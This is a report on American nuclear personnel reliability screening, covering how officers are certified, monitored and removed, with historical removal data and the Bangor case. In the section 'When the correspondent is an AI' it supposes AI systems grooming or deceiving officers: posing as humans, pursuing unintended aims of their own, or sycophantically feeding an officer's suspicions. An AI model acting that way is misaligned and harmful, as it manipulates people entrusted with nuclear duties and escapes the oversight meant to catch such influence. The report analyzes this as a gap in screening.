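# Personnel reliability screening and the manipulability of individual nuclear officers

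## Who handles nuclear weapons, and the ways one of them could be turned

Personnel reliability screening is how nuclear-armed states choose the people who work with their nuclear weapons, certify them as fit for duty, and monitor them for as long as they do the work. The best documented system is American. The Defense Department runs the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) for people with nuclear weapons duties, and the Energy Department runs a counterpart, the Human Reliability Program (HRP), for people with access to nuclear weapons, materials and certain facilities. The PRP screens mainly for drug and alcohol misuse, mental disorder, misconduct and carelessness. The separate security clearance system handles most of the search for spies.

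All such programs face the problem that people change after they pass the entrance examination. Someone, or something, that an officer talks to might change her even after she has passed every check. For most of the nuclear age, only another person could hold the kind of long, attentive conversation that might do this, but now software can too.

In *NC3 Insider Threats*, a paper on betrayal and error inside nuclear command, control and communications, Schouten (2019) suggests that more people develop a harmful motive on the job than arrive with one. He cites a report by advisers on American infrastructure, a British study of insiders and an American intelligence project on spies, so the evidence comes from outside the nuclear forces. If the same is true there, even very strict screening before hiring will be of limited use in the long run, as he concludes.

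### The jobs

Only the President can authorize the use of American nuclear weapons. His military advisers may counsel him, but they must then transmit and implement his order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command and control. People work at every stage of the process that leads to his decision. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes that process as a long one that runs through many interdependent systems, sometimes over weeks and sometimes in minutes.

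Early-warning operators watch data from satellites and radars for signs of a missile launch and judge whether an alarm is real. The best known is Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in September 1983 when a Soviet system showed five American missiles approaching. According to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), he thought five were too few for a real attack, knew that the system was new, and did not report an attack. Intelligence analysts work more slowly, assessing what an adversary has and what it is likely to do. Command-post officers check that an order is genuine and send it to crews as a coded instruction called an emergency action message. The network that carries these messages and much of the warning data consists of 250 ground, space and airborne systems, by one estimate given in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear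 communications.

The crews of missile launch centers, bombers and submarines carry out launch orders. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) quotes an instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, that expresses the crews' performance as the probability that they will receive a valid message and do everything needed to commit a weapon when directed. The crews work alongside maintainers, who repair and modify warheads, missiles and aircraft, as well as guards, drivers and crane operators.

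The PRP sorts these jobs by a person's "access" to nuclear weapons and "technical knowledge" of them. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), which combines the Defense Department's rules with the Air Force's additions, defines access as the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, a critical part of its system or the material that controls its use. Technical knowledge means knowing enough to do so in a way that normal monitoring could miss. People with both hold "critical" positions, as do those who control launch codes and emergency action messages. This group includes missile crews, bomber pilots and many maintainers. A crane operator, who has access without the knowledge, holds a "controlled" position. So do most guards, though the Air Force screens its own guards through a parallel program with the same essential elements. Clerks and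 cooks without access need no certification.

The manual's table of example positions does not list warning operators or intelligence analysts separately, though some of them might fall under a broad entry for people who could harm the performance of near-single points of failure in the command system. These categories make sense for a program that developed around weapons and codes, but they fit less well for people who exert influence through what others come to believe, as a warning officer does in a crisis.

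### Locks, partners and observers

The Department of Defense requires its nuclear command and control system to ensure that authorized orders take effect under all conditions and to prevent unauthorized access to weapons or their unauthorized use. Two layers of defense serve the second purpose: devices and procedures that limit what anyone can do, whatever their intentions, and the selection and monitoring of the people who handle the weapons.

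Codes are the clearest example of the first layer. U.S. Air Force doctrine cites permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon without entering an authorized code. The two-person rule, also part of this layer, requires that no one be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls, so that each person can detect a wrong act by the other. The layout of missile launch centers enforces this rule. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes how a launch takes two keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed.

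The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires each person in a two-person team to hold a reliability certification, know the safety requirements of the task, and be able to spot an incorrect act promptly. Each must also step in to stop such an act and report it. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person in a marked "no-lone zone" has an opportunity to tamper, whether or not they do. Two people who hold only interim certifications may not form a team.

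The procedure therefore depends on the screening, since a partner is useful only if he or she is reliable. The rule catches wrong acts, but if both partners sincerely believe the same false thing, neither will see anything wrong in what the other does. The instruction also applies the rule only to weapons, weapon systems and critical components, so any review of an intelligence assessment before it reaches a commander has to come from somewhere else.

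The second layer begins before a person starts work, with a review of medical and personnel records, an interview and a drug test. After certification, commanders, medical staff and peers keep observing the person on and off duty, a process called continuing evaluation. Everyone in the PRP must report circumstances, including their own, that might affect reliability.

### Clearance and certification

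Newcomers to the subject often confuse two decisions that different people make for different reasons. An invented officer, Captain Pell, can illustrate the difference. She stands watch at a command post and passes on emergency action messages, so she holds a critical position.

Pell needs a security clearance, a government finding that she may see classified information. Her post requires a Top Secret clearance, while a controlled position requires only Secret. Adjudicators at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency decide whether to grant the clearance based on a background investigation, which includes record checks and interviews with people who know her.

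She must also be certified for nuclear duty by her certifying official, the commander or other official who judges whether she is reliable enough. The Department of the Air Force's manual requires this official to have enough personal contact with subordinates to keep judging their reliability. He confirms her clearance, reviews the rest of her file, interviews her, and decides for himself.

If Pell loses her clearance, she also loses her certification, but she can be taken off nuclear duty without losing her clearance. Her commander can remove her for two weeks because she is taking a sedating painkiller, which is no reason to doubt that she can keep a secret. Under the manual, even decertification, the removal of a certified person from nuclear duty, is neither a punishment nor a judgment about her fitness for other work.

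Under this division of labor, a slow change in Pell's loyalties is formally the concern chiefly of the clearance system, which now relies in part on continuous vetting, or automated checks of records. But the people best placed to notice the change are her supervisor and crewmates, who are on the certification side. The manual requires supervisors to pass on anything that bears on the clearance or on the separate insider-threat program, but this depends on someone noticing the change first.

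### Recruitment, deception, radicalization, grooming

Suppose that Pell, two years after certification, has spent many evenings exchanging messages with a correspondent she has never met, who may or may not be human.

In recruitment, an outside party gets a person to serve it knowingly. Pell agrees to supply information or do something at work, knowing that her service forbids it, and hides it. Motives vary, and money explains spying much better in some periods than in others. Schouten cites a Defense Department study of American espionage cases in which 74% of the spies of the 1980s acted for money alone, compared with 7% of those from 1990 to 2007. Divided loyalties motivated 57% of the later group. These are known cases, so spies who escaped notice may have had other motives. Blackmail also counts as recruitment here, because a coerced Pell still knows that she is serving someone else.

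Deception can make an officer act wrongly while she remains loyal, by making her believe something false. Pell might come to believe that a certain kind of message is a known equipment fault, and discount a real one. She would think she was doing her duty and have nothing to hide, so if an interviewer asked whether she had betrayed her trust, she would honestly say no.

Radicalization is the gradual adoption of beliefs that justify breaking the law or one's oath for a cause. Pell needs no handler or instructions for this. After a year of argument, she may conclude that some higher duty outweighs her oath, and decide for herself what to do about it. She knows what she believes and, by the end, what she intends, though early on she could truthfully say that she planned nothing. What she hides is harder to predict, since some people in her position would keep quiet, while others would talk freely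 for months because they regarded their views as ordinary conscience.

Grooming differs from the others because it is a means. It is the building of trust or attachment over time to get a person to do what she would at first refuse. While it is happening, Pell knows only that she has a friend. She intends no harm, and she may mention the friendship to colleagues or keep it private for ordinary reasons. Only the friend has an ulterior purpose. Grooming may lead to nothing, or it may end in recruitment if the friend finally asks and she agrees, in radicalization if she adopts the friend's convictions, or in deception if she believes what the friend tells her because the friend has never been wrong before.

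Existing categories of insider, a person with authorized access who could misuse it knowingly or not, cover part of this. *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide for civil nuclear facilities, distinguishes an "insider adversary", who acts with awareness, intent and motivation, from an "unwitting insider", whom an adversary exploits without that person's awareness. Pell would be an insider adversary if she acted after being recruited or radicalized, and an unwitting insider if she were deceived. The guide's example of unwitting help is clicking a malicious link in an email, which takes a second or two. Halfway through a year of grooming, Pell fits neither category well, because she has done nothing yet and may stay an unwitting insider or become an adversary.

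The four ways can also combine. Pell might agree to work in secret for a group she believes is campaigning for disarmament, when a foreign intelligence service is behind it. This would be recruitment, because she knowingly serves an outsider, and also deception, because she is wrong about who the outsider is.

### When the correspondent is an AI

Public debate about AI and nuclear weapons has mostly concerned AI inside the command system. Messmer discusses AI that reads early-warning data, and notes that Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay from the London defense institute RUSI, places the larger effect in how machines help humans think about escalation and risk. An agreement about launch decisions does not cover that influence or the conversations an officer has with AI at home.

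AI-mediated contact here takes three forms, which differ in what Pell knows about the other side. She may knowingly talk to an AI, such as a chatbot on her phone or an assistant that her employer supplies. She may talk to an AI that poses as a person, in which case she is mistaken from the start about what she is talking to. Or a person may write to her with an AI's help, perhaps in better English than his own or to many people at once. In that third case, investigators could in principle identify the person.

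In all three forms, the conversation could serve a person's purposes, an AI's own or no one's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes persuasion and manipulation among the AI capabilities that could do mass harm, and traces such harm to malicious people, misaligned AI systems or a failure in the system. A state that directs an AI at Pell is doing what intelligence services have always done, with a new tool. An AI acting on its own aims, which nobody intended it to have, has no sponsoring government for counterintelligence officers to find, and its approach need not involve an embassy, a payment or a courier. A failure involves no adversary. For example, a chatbot might feed Pell's worst suspicions because its training made it agreeable.

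Pell may be unable to tell these apart, because the same words could reach her screen in every case. A state's AI can present itself as an independent mind with a message for humanity, and an AI with its own aims can claim to speak for a government, including hers. Even if she reported the whole exchange to her commander, her account might not establish who, if anyone, had been talking to her.

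## What the American program means by reliability

The PRP dates from the early 1960s, and the fears behind it are a few years older. Iklé (1958), in the RAND memorandum *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, dealt with weapons that might go off by mistake or because someone acted without orders. He proposed hardware remedies, including locks on the weapons and sensors that would stop a warhead from firing unless they detected an authorized use.

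Hardware offers less protection against people whose work requires them to open the locks. Military psychiatrists of the period worried that such a person might break down. *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986), a physician's review, quotes a 1957 article that called the psychotic serviceman a severe danger to himself, to those around him and to his unit's mission. It also quotes a 1963 article on the Navy, according to which the most dangerous situations had involved men who showed no sign of disturbance when they first took up sensitive duties. This was an early argument for continuing to watch people after selection. Drugs now take up much of the rulebook, but by Abrams's account the military did not treat drug use as an important problem among nuclear personnel until 1970.

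The official wording has long included loyalty. A 1981 directive that Abrams quotes reserved nuclear positions for people of "unswerving loyalty, integrity, trustworthiness, and discretion of the highest order." *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016), the instruction that sets the program's standards, defines reliability as an honest and trustworthy character, a steady temperament, skill at the job, and "unquestioned loyalty and allegiance to the United States." The detailed rules give commanders very little help in judging loyalty, though they give a good deal for the other traits.

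Those rules are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual that the Air Force reissued with its own additions in April 2024. The Pentagon has not revised the underlying text since then. In July 2026 *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list from the renamed Department of War, still showed the manual at its fourth change, from May 2022, which only updated references and office names. In September 2026 the department's *DoW Issuances* showed the instruction at its third change, from October 2019.

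### A missile officer goes through the program

Lieutenant Adair, an invented officer, is about to receive his commission and has orders to a missile base. His screening starts before he leaves for training, with what the Department of the Air Force calls administrative qualification. This step applies the same standards as the final certification, so that the service finds most problems before it sends someone to a nuclear post. A central office does this for most serving personnel, but new officers like Adair go through it where they earn their commissions. From then until he reports to the base, his old unit must monitor him and report anything that might affect his eligibility.

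Missile crew members hold critical positions, so Adair needs the more thorough of two background investigations and eligibility for Top Secret information. He fills in Standard Form 86, a long government questionnaire that covers many subjects, including his past addresses, relatives, foreign contacts and debts, and he will fill it in again every five years. If the base needs him before the investigation is complete, his commander may certify him on an interim basis. He must already have Secret eligibility, and she and the base security office must have read his questionnaire and accepted the risk. His badge will show that his status is interim. The Air Force allows no interim certification for controlled positions, which are less sensitive, because they require only Secret eligibility and there is no lower level on which to base an interim decision.

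A clinician specially trained for the program, whom the manual calls the competent medical authority, then reviews all of Adair's health and dental records, because he has never held nuclear duty. The clinician alone decides which medical facts bear on reliability. She may describe them to the commander in general terms to protect Adair's privacy, but she must include everything that could count against him. If the records are too thin, she examines him herself and brings in a mental health specialist "when indicated." The PRP has no routine psychological test. Files from the family advocacy program, which handles abuse in military families, do not count as health records.

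His commander, who is also his certifying official, then reviews his personnel file and any other information available locally. She must interview him in person and may not conduct the interview as part of a newcomers' briefing. She explains the standards and his duty to report problems, both his own and those of colleagues in the program. She chooses the questions herself, using the manual's suitability factors as a guide.

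Adair also takes a drug test within 30 duty days before or after his certification. Military members of the program then take at least one every calendar year.

Before she signs, the commander must be satisfied that Adair is dependable, alert, technically capable of doing the job and flexible enough to work in an emergency. He must also get on well with others, be honest and emotionally steady, have sound judgment and be loyal to the United States. Finally, he needs "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty," which concerns his opinions more than the other requirements do. An officer who came to believe that nuclear deterrence was immoral could fail this requirement without breaking any rule, but only if he revealed his belief.

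Critical positions also include people who can "directly or indirectly" cause the launch or use of a nuclear weapon. The manual's examples do not include an officer whose warning of an attack leads to a launch order, though a broad reading of "indirectly" might. The certifying official normally holds a position in the program herself, in the highest category in her unit. Her superior, the reviewing official, certifies her and checks her decisions to remove people.

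Continuing evaluation begins once Adair is on crew. Under the manual, the combined observations of his commander, his peers and others should provide enough detail for a thorough evaluation. Adair has agreed to let his commander and the medical staff look at certain records of his life on and off duty. The manual gives medical, mental health, police, employment and credit records as examples, and does not list private correspondence. He must tell doctors that he is in the program before they treat him, and he must report outside treatment that might affect his reliability, including video consultations. If he is away for more than 60 days where nobody can evaluate him, the unit screens his records for that period and his commander interviews him again before he returns to duty.

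People in designated command-and-control positions also face random polygraph examinations of "counterintelligence scope," which cover a short list of subjects, chiefly espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information and unreported foreign contacts. The Pentagon designates the positions under a classified directive, so it is unclear from the public manual whether a missile officer like Adair would be in one. The examinations are the only direct search for spies that the PRP itself requires, and they are meant to find people who know they are hiding something, whereas a deceived officer is not aware of hiding anything.

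### Suspension, removal and return

Suppose the police arrest Adair for drunk driving. The rules require his suspension from nuclear duty after any alcohol-related incident. They also require suspension after any sign of suicidal behavior, until a mental health assessment is complete. In most other situations, the commander decides whether to suspend him. A suspension lasts up to three months, and she may extend it by three months at a time, up to a total of one year. If the reason for the suspension no longer applies by then, he returns to his crew. Otherwise, the unit must finish decertifying him before the year is over.

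To decertify Adair, the commander gives him her reasons in writing within 15 working days of her decision. The reviewing official then examines the case and may ask Adair, the medical staff or others for more information. If the official agrees with her, the decertification becomes part of Adair's permanent record; otherwise, the unit destroys the case file.

An officer removed from the program can be reinstated. His request goes up the chain of command to the nuclear staff at Air Force headquarters, with evidence that the original problem has ended or no longer impairs his reliability. If he was diagnosed with alcohol use disorder, he must first complete intensive treatment, comply strictly with a year of aftercare and obtain a favorable prognosis from a psychological evaluation. He then goes through the initial screening again.

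This process works best for problems that leave evidence and have a recognizable end, such as an arrest with a known date or a course of treatment with a completion certificate. An officer would probably find it harder to submit evidence that he no longer held a strong belief or no longer trusted a particular friend.

### The nine suitability factors

The manual gives certifying officials nine suitability factors, each with conditions that should raise concern and others that might ease it. Officials are supposed to weigh the whole person and reach a commonsense judgment.

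Personal conduct is the broadest factor. It covers dishonesty, repeated rule-breaking, false information, known association with people involved in crime, and behavior that leaves someone open to coercion. The next factor, emotional, mental and personality disorders, also includes a poor attitude or lack of motivation. Financial considerations include unpaid debts and unexplained wealth. The reasoning is that people short of money may turn to crime, and that sudden wealth may come from it. Criminal conduct counts even if nobody brought charges.

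Two factors concern drugs and alcohol, and they contain the manual's most detailed conditions on diagnosis, treatment and relapse. Cannabis use before joining the service does not necessarily exclude a candidate. The remaining three factors are sexual harassment and assault, security violations, and misuse of information technology. The last concerns government systems and rules, and covers unauthorized entry, tampering, and bringing in or taking out software and equipment. It does not cover what a person does on his own phone at home unless that breaks such a rule.

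Most of the mitigating conditions depend on how recent the behavior is, whether it was isolated, and whether the person has dealt with it. These criteria are sensible for a bar fight or a missed loan payment, but they suit gradual change less well, because it may include no single incident that stands out and its most recent stage may be the most serious.

Some findings leave the commander no choice. She must remove or reject anyone who:

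- has a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder and then fails, or does not take part in, the prescribed treatment;
- has trafficked in, grown, made or sold illegal drugs, cannabis included;
- has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks;
- has a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder;
- has had a security clearance revoked; or
- has lost her confidence in his or her reliability.

The Air Force adds a positive drug test, once an investigation has substantiated it. The flashback rule dates back to at least 1983, when Air Force regulations quoted by Abrams required permanent removal for LSD use because the drug's effects might return without warning.

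Loss of confidence depends on the commander's own state of mind, whereas the other entries record facts that a doctor, a laboratory or an adjudicator has established. It appears twice in the manual, as a warning sign under personal conduct and as a ground for mandatory removal. In principle it could apply to an officer whose loyalties seem to be shifting in a way that no other entry covers.

The reviewing official must approve a decertification, so the commander needs reasons she can put in writing. In its additions, the Air Force also warns that the program is not a "quality control tool" for removing people solely to avoid risk. This protects officers from nervous or vindictive superiors. It also means that a commander who merely senses a change in one of her officers has weak grounds for doing anything except suspending him while she finds out more.

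### What the clearance asks that the PRP does not

Security clearance adjudicators use a longer list. It comes from Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2016 and which took effect in June 2017. Its 13 guidelines also pair causes for concern with mitigating conditions. Nine of the guidelines have close counterparts among the PRP's suitability factors.

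| Clearance guideline | Nearest PRP suitability factor |
|---|---|
| Allegiance to the United States | None |
| Foreign influence | None |
| Foreign preference | None |
| Sexual behavior | Sexual harassment and assault |
| Personal conduct | Personal conduct |
| Financial considerations | Financial considerations |
| Alcohol consumption | Alcohol use disorder and alcohol-related incidents |
| Drug involvement and substance misuse | Substance or drug misuse and drug incidents |
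| Psychological conditions | Emotional, mental and personality disorders |
| Criminal conduct | Criminal conduct |
| Handling protected information | Security violations |
| Outside activities | None |
| Use of information technology | Misuse of information technology systems |

The four guidelines without a counterpart all concern a person's ties to something other than the service. The allegiance guideline covers involvement in espionage, sabotage, terrorism or sedition, and sympathy or association with people who pursue such aims. The foreign preference guideline covers acting as if another country's interests came first. The outside activities guideline covers paid or unpaid work that conflicts with a person's security duties, such as work for a foreign government or organization.

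The foreign influence guideline comes closest to addressing manipulation. Under it, adjudicators consider any form of contact with citizens or residents of a foreign country if that contact raises the risk of exploitation, inducement, manipulation, pressure or coercion. The clearance system therefore covers manipulation by a correspondent, including one the person has met only online, but this guideline applies only if the correspondent is foreign. An American extremist would fall under the allegiance guideline, if any, and a commercial chatbot that nobody abroad controls fits neither guideline well.

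The PRP requires allegiance, both in its definition of reliability and among the qualities a commander must find in a candidate. But the factors meant to guide her judgment have no entry for allegiance, and she relies mostly on the candidate's security clearance.

Dividing the work this way makes sense because investigators and adjudicators can check foreign travel, relatives and business interests in ways a squadron commander cannot. A commander free to judge her subordinates' allegiance might also start to judge their politics. The two systems still exchange information. When a commander suspends someone, the base security office decides whether the matter should also go to continuous vetting or the insider-threat program. It also alerts the unit when a security report may call for a suspension. Air Force investigators must also notify the commander of suitability factors they come across.

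But the unit's list of things to notice leaves out the signs that would matter most to the clearance system. The Air Force would also find it hard to close this gap alone, because under the Defense Department's manual the services may write procedures for applying it but may not add requirements. The Air Force's extra rule on drug tests suggests the prohibition is somewhat flexible, though adding a factor on foreign contacts would be a much larger step.

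One of the manual's clauses on personal conduct partly fills the gap by directing commanders to consider conduct, or concealment of information, that makes a person more vulnerable to coercion or exploitation. Its examples are activities that would damage someone's standing if they became known, or expose the person to blackmail. A secret affair or a hidden debt would count.

"Exploitation" could also stretch to cover an officer who conceals a close relationship with a stranger online. It would be much harder to apply to an officer who openly tells his crewmates about a friend who has changed his view of the world, because he is hiding nothing. The neighboring condition about criminal associates has a similar limit, because it applies only when the association is "known or witting."

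### What the codes can record

When the Air Force decertifies someone or permanently disqualifies a candidate, the unit enters a cause code in the personnel system. There are eight.

| Code | What it records |
|---|---|
| A200 | Personal conduct or loss of confidence |
| B800 | Alcohol problems, whether a diagnosis or an incident |
| C400 | Crime |
| E900 | Misuse of drugs or other substances |
| J600 | Sexual harassment, financial considerations or a medical condition other than a disorder |
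| M300 | Medical reasons, or emotional, mental and personality disorders |
| Q500 | Other, with remarks |
| S150 | Clearance revoked or not obtained, or security violations |

A second set of codes adds detail for some categories but not others. For drugs, it distinguishes narcotics, depressants, stimulants, cannabis, hallucinogens and steroids. J600 has separate entries for "attitude or lack of motivation" and for "mood and feeling." The manual does not break down A200 or S150, the two codes most likely to cover a case of divided loyalty. An officer who lost his clearance over foreign contacts would therefore look the same in the coded data as one who repeatedly mishandled classified papers.

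When several causes apply, the unit records only the highest-ranked one, and drugs, alcohol and medical reasons top the ranking. Personal conduct and loss of confidence rank sixth of the eight causes. If an officer began drinking heavily while an outsider was cultivating him, and his commander learned of both, the unit would record only alcohol as the cause.

The yearly report that each service sends to the Pentagon does not show how common disloyalty is either. Its recommended format counts decertifications under eight of the nine suitability factors, leaving out misuse of information technology, and adds a line for disqualifying medical conditions. It has no line for allegiance, foreign influence, or "other." Low or missing numbers for disloyalty therefore cannot show that it is rare. The written case files may hold information about disloyalty that the codes and annual forms leave out.

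### The Air Force's armed guards

The Air Force has a parallel program for its own guards, called Arming and Use of Force. The Defense Department's manual permits this by letting the head of each military department write reliability rules specifically for guards. The Air Force calls the two programs together its Personnel Reliability Assurance Program.

The Air Force must still meet nine essential elements for guards. These come from the 2016 instruction, apply to the program as a whole, and are separate from the nine suitability factors. They are American citizenship, a clearance, full qualification for the job, a certifying official's verification of reliability, continuing evaluation, a medical evaluation, a review of personnel files, an interview, and the personal qualities that Adair's commander had to find in him, including allegiance. The Air Force describes its two programs as functionally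 the same on these points but administered differently. Guards follow a chapter of the service's instruction on arming and the use of force, and like other military members of the program they take a drug test every calendar year.

### The Energy Department's program

The Energy Department's laboratories and plants design, build, maintain and dismantle American warheads, so its HRP covers many people who handle weapons or their explosive cores before and after the military does. The program's rules are in Part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the department adopted in 2004, merging two older programs, and revised in 2018. They apply to people who work hands-on with nuclear explosives, to those with access to the quantities of plutonium or enriched uranium that need the strongest protection, and to some who guard or transport them.

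Adair would recognize the outline of the HRP, but it repeats more of its checks. Every 12 months each person goes through a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a check of their security file. Each person also takes random drug and alcohol tests at least once in that period, while the PRP manual requires only the drug test. The HRP also requires a counterintelligence evaluation, which can include a polygraph. Its rule on hallucinogens is less strict. It bars people who have used them in the past five years or had flashbacks from earlier use, but not everyone who has ever tried them. People who lose their certification can ask for a formal hearing.

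The regulation also gives supervisors a fuller list of warning signs, including deceitful behavior, threats, recurring financial irresponsibility, unusual stress, hostility toward fellow workers or authority, uncontrolled anger, moodiness, depression and "significant behavioral changes." The last of these comes closer to describing gradual change than any of the PRP's nine factors, but it requires the change to show in behavior, and a person's beliefs can change a great deal before that happens.

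The largest difference is the psychological evaluation. A program-approved psychologist gives each candidate a standard written test and a semi-structured interview, in which the questions can vary with the candidate's answers. The interview takes place every year and the test every third year. Together they help the program's doctors find mental disorders, personality disorders and behavioral problems that could impair judgment or reliability.

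The test and the interview are meant to detect illness and instability, not to measure how readily a healthy person trusts a stranger or gives in to a patient argument. A psychologist might notice such a tendency in conversation and report it. But a stable, sociable and conscientious employee who was also unusually easy to persuade could answer every question honestly and pass.

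## What the American program has caught and missed

Between 1975 and 1990 the American military removed about 66,000 people from nuclear duty as unreliable. The best public record of these removals comes from Herbert Abrams, the physician who wrote the 1986 review of human instability in the nuclear forces. He collected the Pentagon's annual reports on the PRP, and *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams 1991) extended his count of removals to 1990.

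### The count of removals

| Year | People certified | People removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

The yearly rate understates how common removal was, because many people served for several years. In his earlier review, Abrams estimated that about 18% of people would lose their certification over four years of service.

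The annual reports sorted removals under six headings. Drugs accounted for 30% of the total.

| Reason | Removals, 1975–1990 |
|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 |
| Court-martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation | 10,132 |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 |
| Negligence | 5,146 |

None of the headings covered disloyalty or foreign contacts. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist who led a ring that sold secrets to the Soviet Union from 1968, held a PRP certification. If his commanders had caught him, the Navy would probably have counted his case under courts-martial, together with cases of theft and desertion.

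The removal rate fell from almost 5% in the early 1980s to about 3% at the end of the decade. Abrams thought the main cause was the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981, and he found no evidence that monitoring had become lax. Removals for drugs dropped sharply, while removals for alcohol rose. The share of removals due to psychiatric or behavioral problems also rose, from 24% to 27%.

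A removal shows that someone noticed a problem and acted on it, but it doesn't show how many other problems went unnoticed or led to no action. In 1982, congressional investigators described an Army nuclear missile battalion where drug dealers said that 125 other people in the unit were users. Twenty-three of the 125 were in the PRP, and they stayed in it because the Army had no hard evidence against them. They would not have appeared in that year's count of removals, although the Army had reason to suspect them.

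Abrams drew a stronger conclusion than his figures support. He inferred from the 1,900 removals in 1990 that at least 1,900 unstable people were working in the nuclear forces at any one time. But the removals were spread over a whole year, and they included people who had merely lost interest in the job. They also left out anyone whose instability went unnoticed. The true number could have been lower or much higher.

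Less data is public for the years after 1990. *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*, a 2014 Center for Public Integrity investigation, cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of about 310 removals across all three services in 2007. This was 1.83% of the people in the program, which implies a total of about 17,000. The Pentagon did not publish the reasons for the removals.

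The Air Force told the Center that in 2013 it removed fewer than 30 officers from critical bomber and missile positions, four of them over drugs. It said it also removed about 275 guards, roughly 4% of the guard force, including 31 over drugs.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) that the PRP covered 10,603 people at the end of 2016: 5,919 in the Air Force, 3,880 in the Navy, 693 in the Marine Corps and 111 in the Army. Another 36,464 members of the Air Force's security forces were certified under its separate program for armed personnel.

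These totals are hard to compare with earlier ones because the arsenal had shrunk since 1990 and the Air Force had moved its guards out of the PRP. In 2012 the Air Force alone had more than 12,000 people in the program, according to *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014).

### Four men at Bangor

The totals don't show what happened in individual cases, such as those at the submarine base at Bangor, Washington. About 5,000 servicemen worked there in 1989, and 1,024 of them held PRP certification. They were responsible for some 1,700 nuclear weapons, most of them aboard Trident submarines. Abrams describes how, within a year, four men connected with the base, all of whom had held certification, killed themselves or other people.

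In January 1989, Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself while on guard duty. For several weeks he had talked about suicide, injured himself, and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. That July, Tommy Metcalf, a fire-control technician on the submarine *Alaska*, murdered an elderly couple in their home. Metcalf was one of the crew members who would carry out an order to fire the submarine's missiles.

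In August, police arrested Commander William Pawlyk, who had once held a command at Bangor, after he stabbed a man and a woman to death. He was running a reserve unit in Oregon at the time, so it is unclear whether anyone was still evaluating him for nuclear duty. The following January, Shyam Drizpaul, a fire-control technician on the submarine *Michigan*, shot and killed two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk, then killed himself. A lawyer for his family disputed the official account.

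Recent reviews of the men had found no grounds for decertifying them, but other people had seen warning signs in at least two of them. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) summarizes the Navy's investigation, which found that Drizpaul's peers knew he drank heavily, carried an unauthorized handgun and said he would have no problem killing anyone. None of this reached his supervisors. Jelly's colleagues said they had not reported his talk of suicide because he was always "joking around."

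In Metcalf's case, the Navy reportedly found no fault with the screening, and Abrams mentions no warning signs. Better reporting by colleagues might therefore have stopped Jelly and Drizpaul but made no difference with Metcalf. Colleagues' silence also matters when the changes are less dramatic. A crew that hears strange remarks every week may come to treat them as part of a man's personality, and the people who know him best may be the slowest to take him seriously.

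Bangor cannot show how often the program missed problems, because Abrams chose it for an unusual cluster of deaths that had already attracted the press. But it does reveal a weakness in peer reporting that extended beyond the base. A senior Pentagon official told GAO that reports from peers rarely alerted supervisors to problems anywhere in the program, and that the rules then in force did not require such reports. The Pentagon was drafting a new directive that required them and warned that anyone who failed to report a problem might have their own reliability questioned.

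GAO also checked files at three sites and found certified people with drunk-driving convictions or a history of drug use. At one site, 6 of the 54 files it examined showed that the person had used drugs before joining the service. The rules left such cases to the commander's judgment, so these certifications were not necessarily mistakes. But the files did not explain why commanders had accepted these people, so auditors could not tell whether the commanders had considered the problems or overlooked them.

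### Boredom and burnout underground

Murder and suicide are rare even in a large force, but many people in nuclear jobs routinely experience isolation, boredom and resentment. Ninety missile launch officers are on duty in underground control centers at any time, on shifts of 24 hours or more. According to Abrams, an officer may spend up to a year below ground over a four-year tour.

Some evidence suggests that such conditions do harm. Abrams cites a comparison of submarine crews with sailors on surface ships between 1968 and 1973. Both groups had passed the same health screening, yet the submariners had twice the rate of psychiatric and neurological illness. This suggests that the job made some people ill, though sailors who volunteered for submarines may have differed from the others in ways the screening did not measure.

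Boredom went along with drug use in the missile fields. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who later became a scholar at Princeton, told the Center for Public Integrity that he used to pass the time at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana by listening to the guards talk on the radio, often about where to find bags of marijuana hidden near the silos. On his last day on duty, in 1974, security officers with dogs caught the cook, the facility manager and the head of security at his site. A base spokesman said Malmstrom had no records that old.

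By 2012, the general in charge of the missile force was worried about its disciplinary record, and the Air Force asked the research organization RAND to look for causes. CBS News' *Troubles with U.S. nuke program run deep*, an Associated Press story from November 2013, describes the unpublished results. RAND held confidential discussions with about 100 launch officers, guards, maintainers and other workers, and gave out a questionnaire that asked how often people felt tired, hopeless or trapped at work, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). RAND counted an average of 4 or more as burnout.

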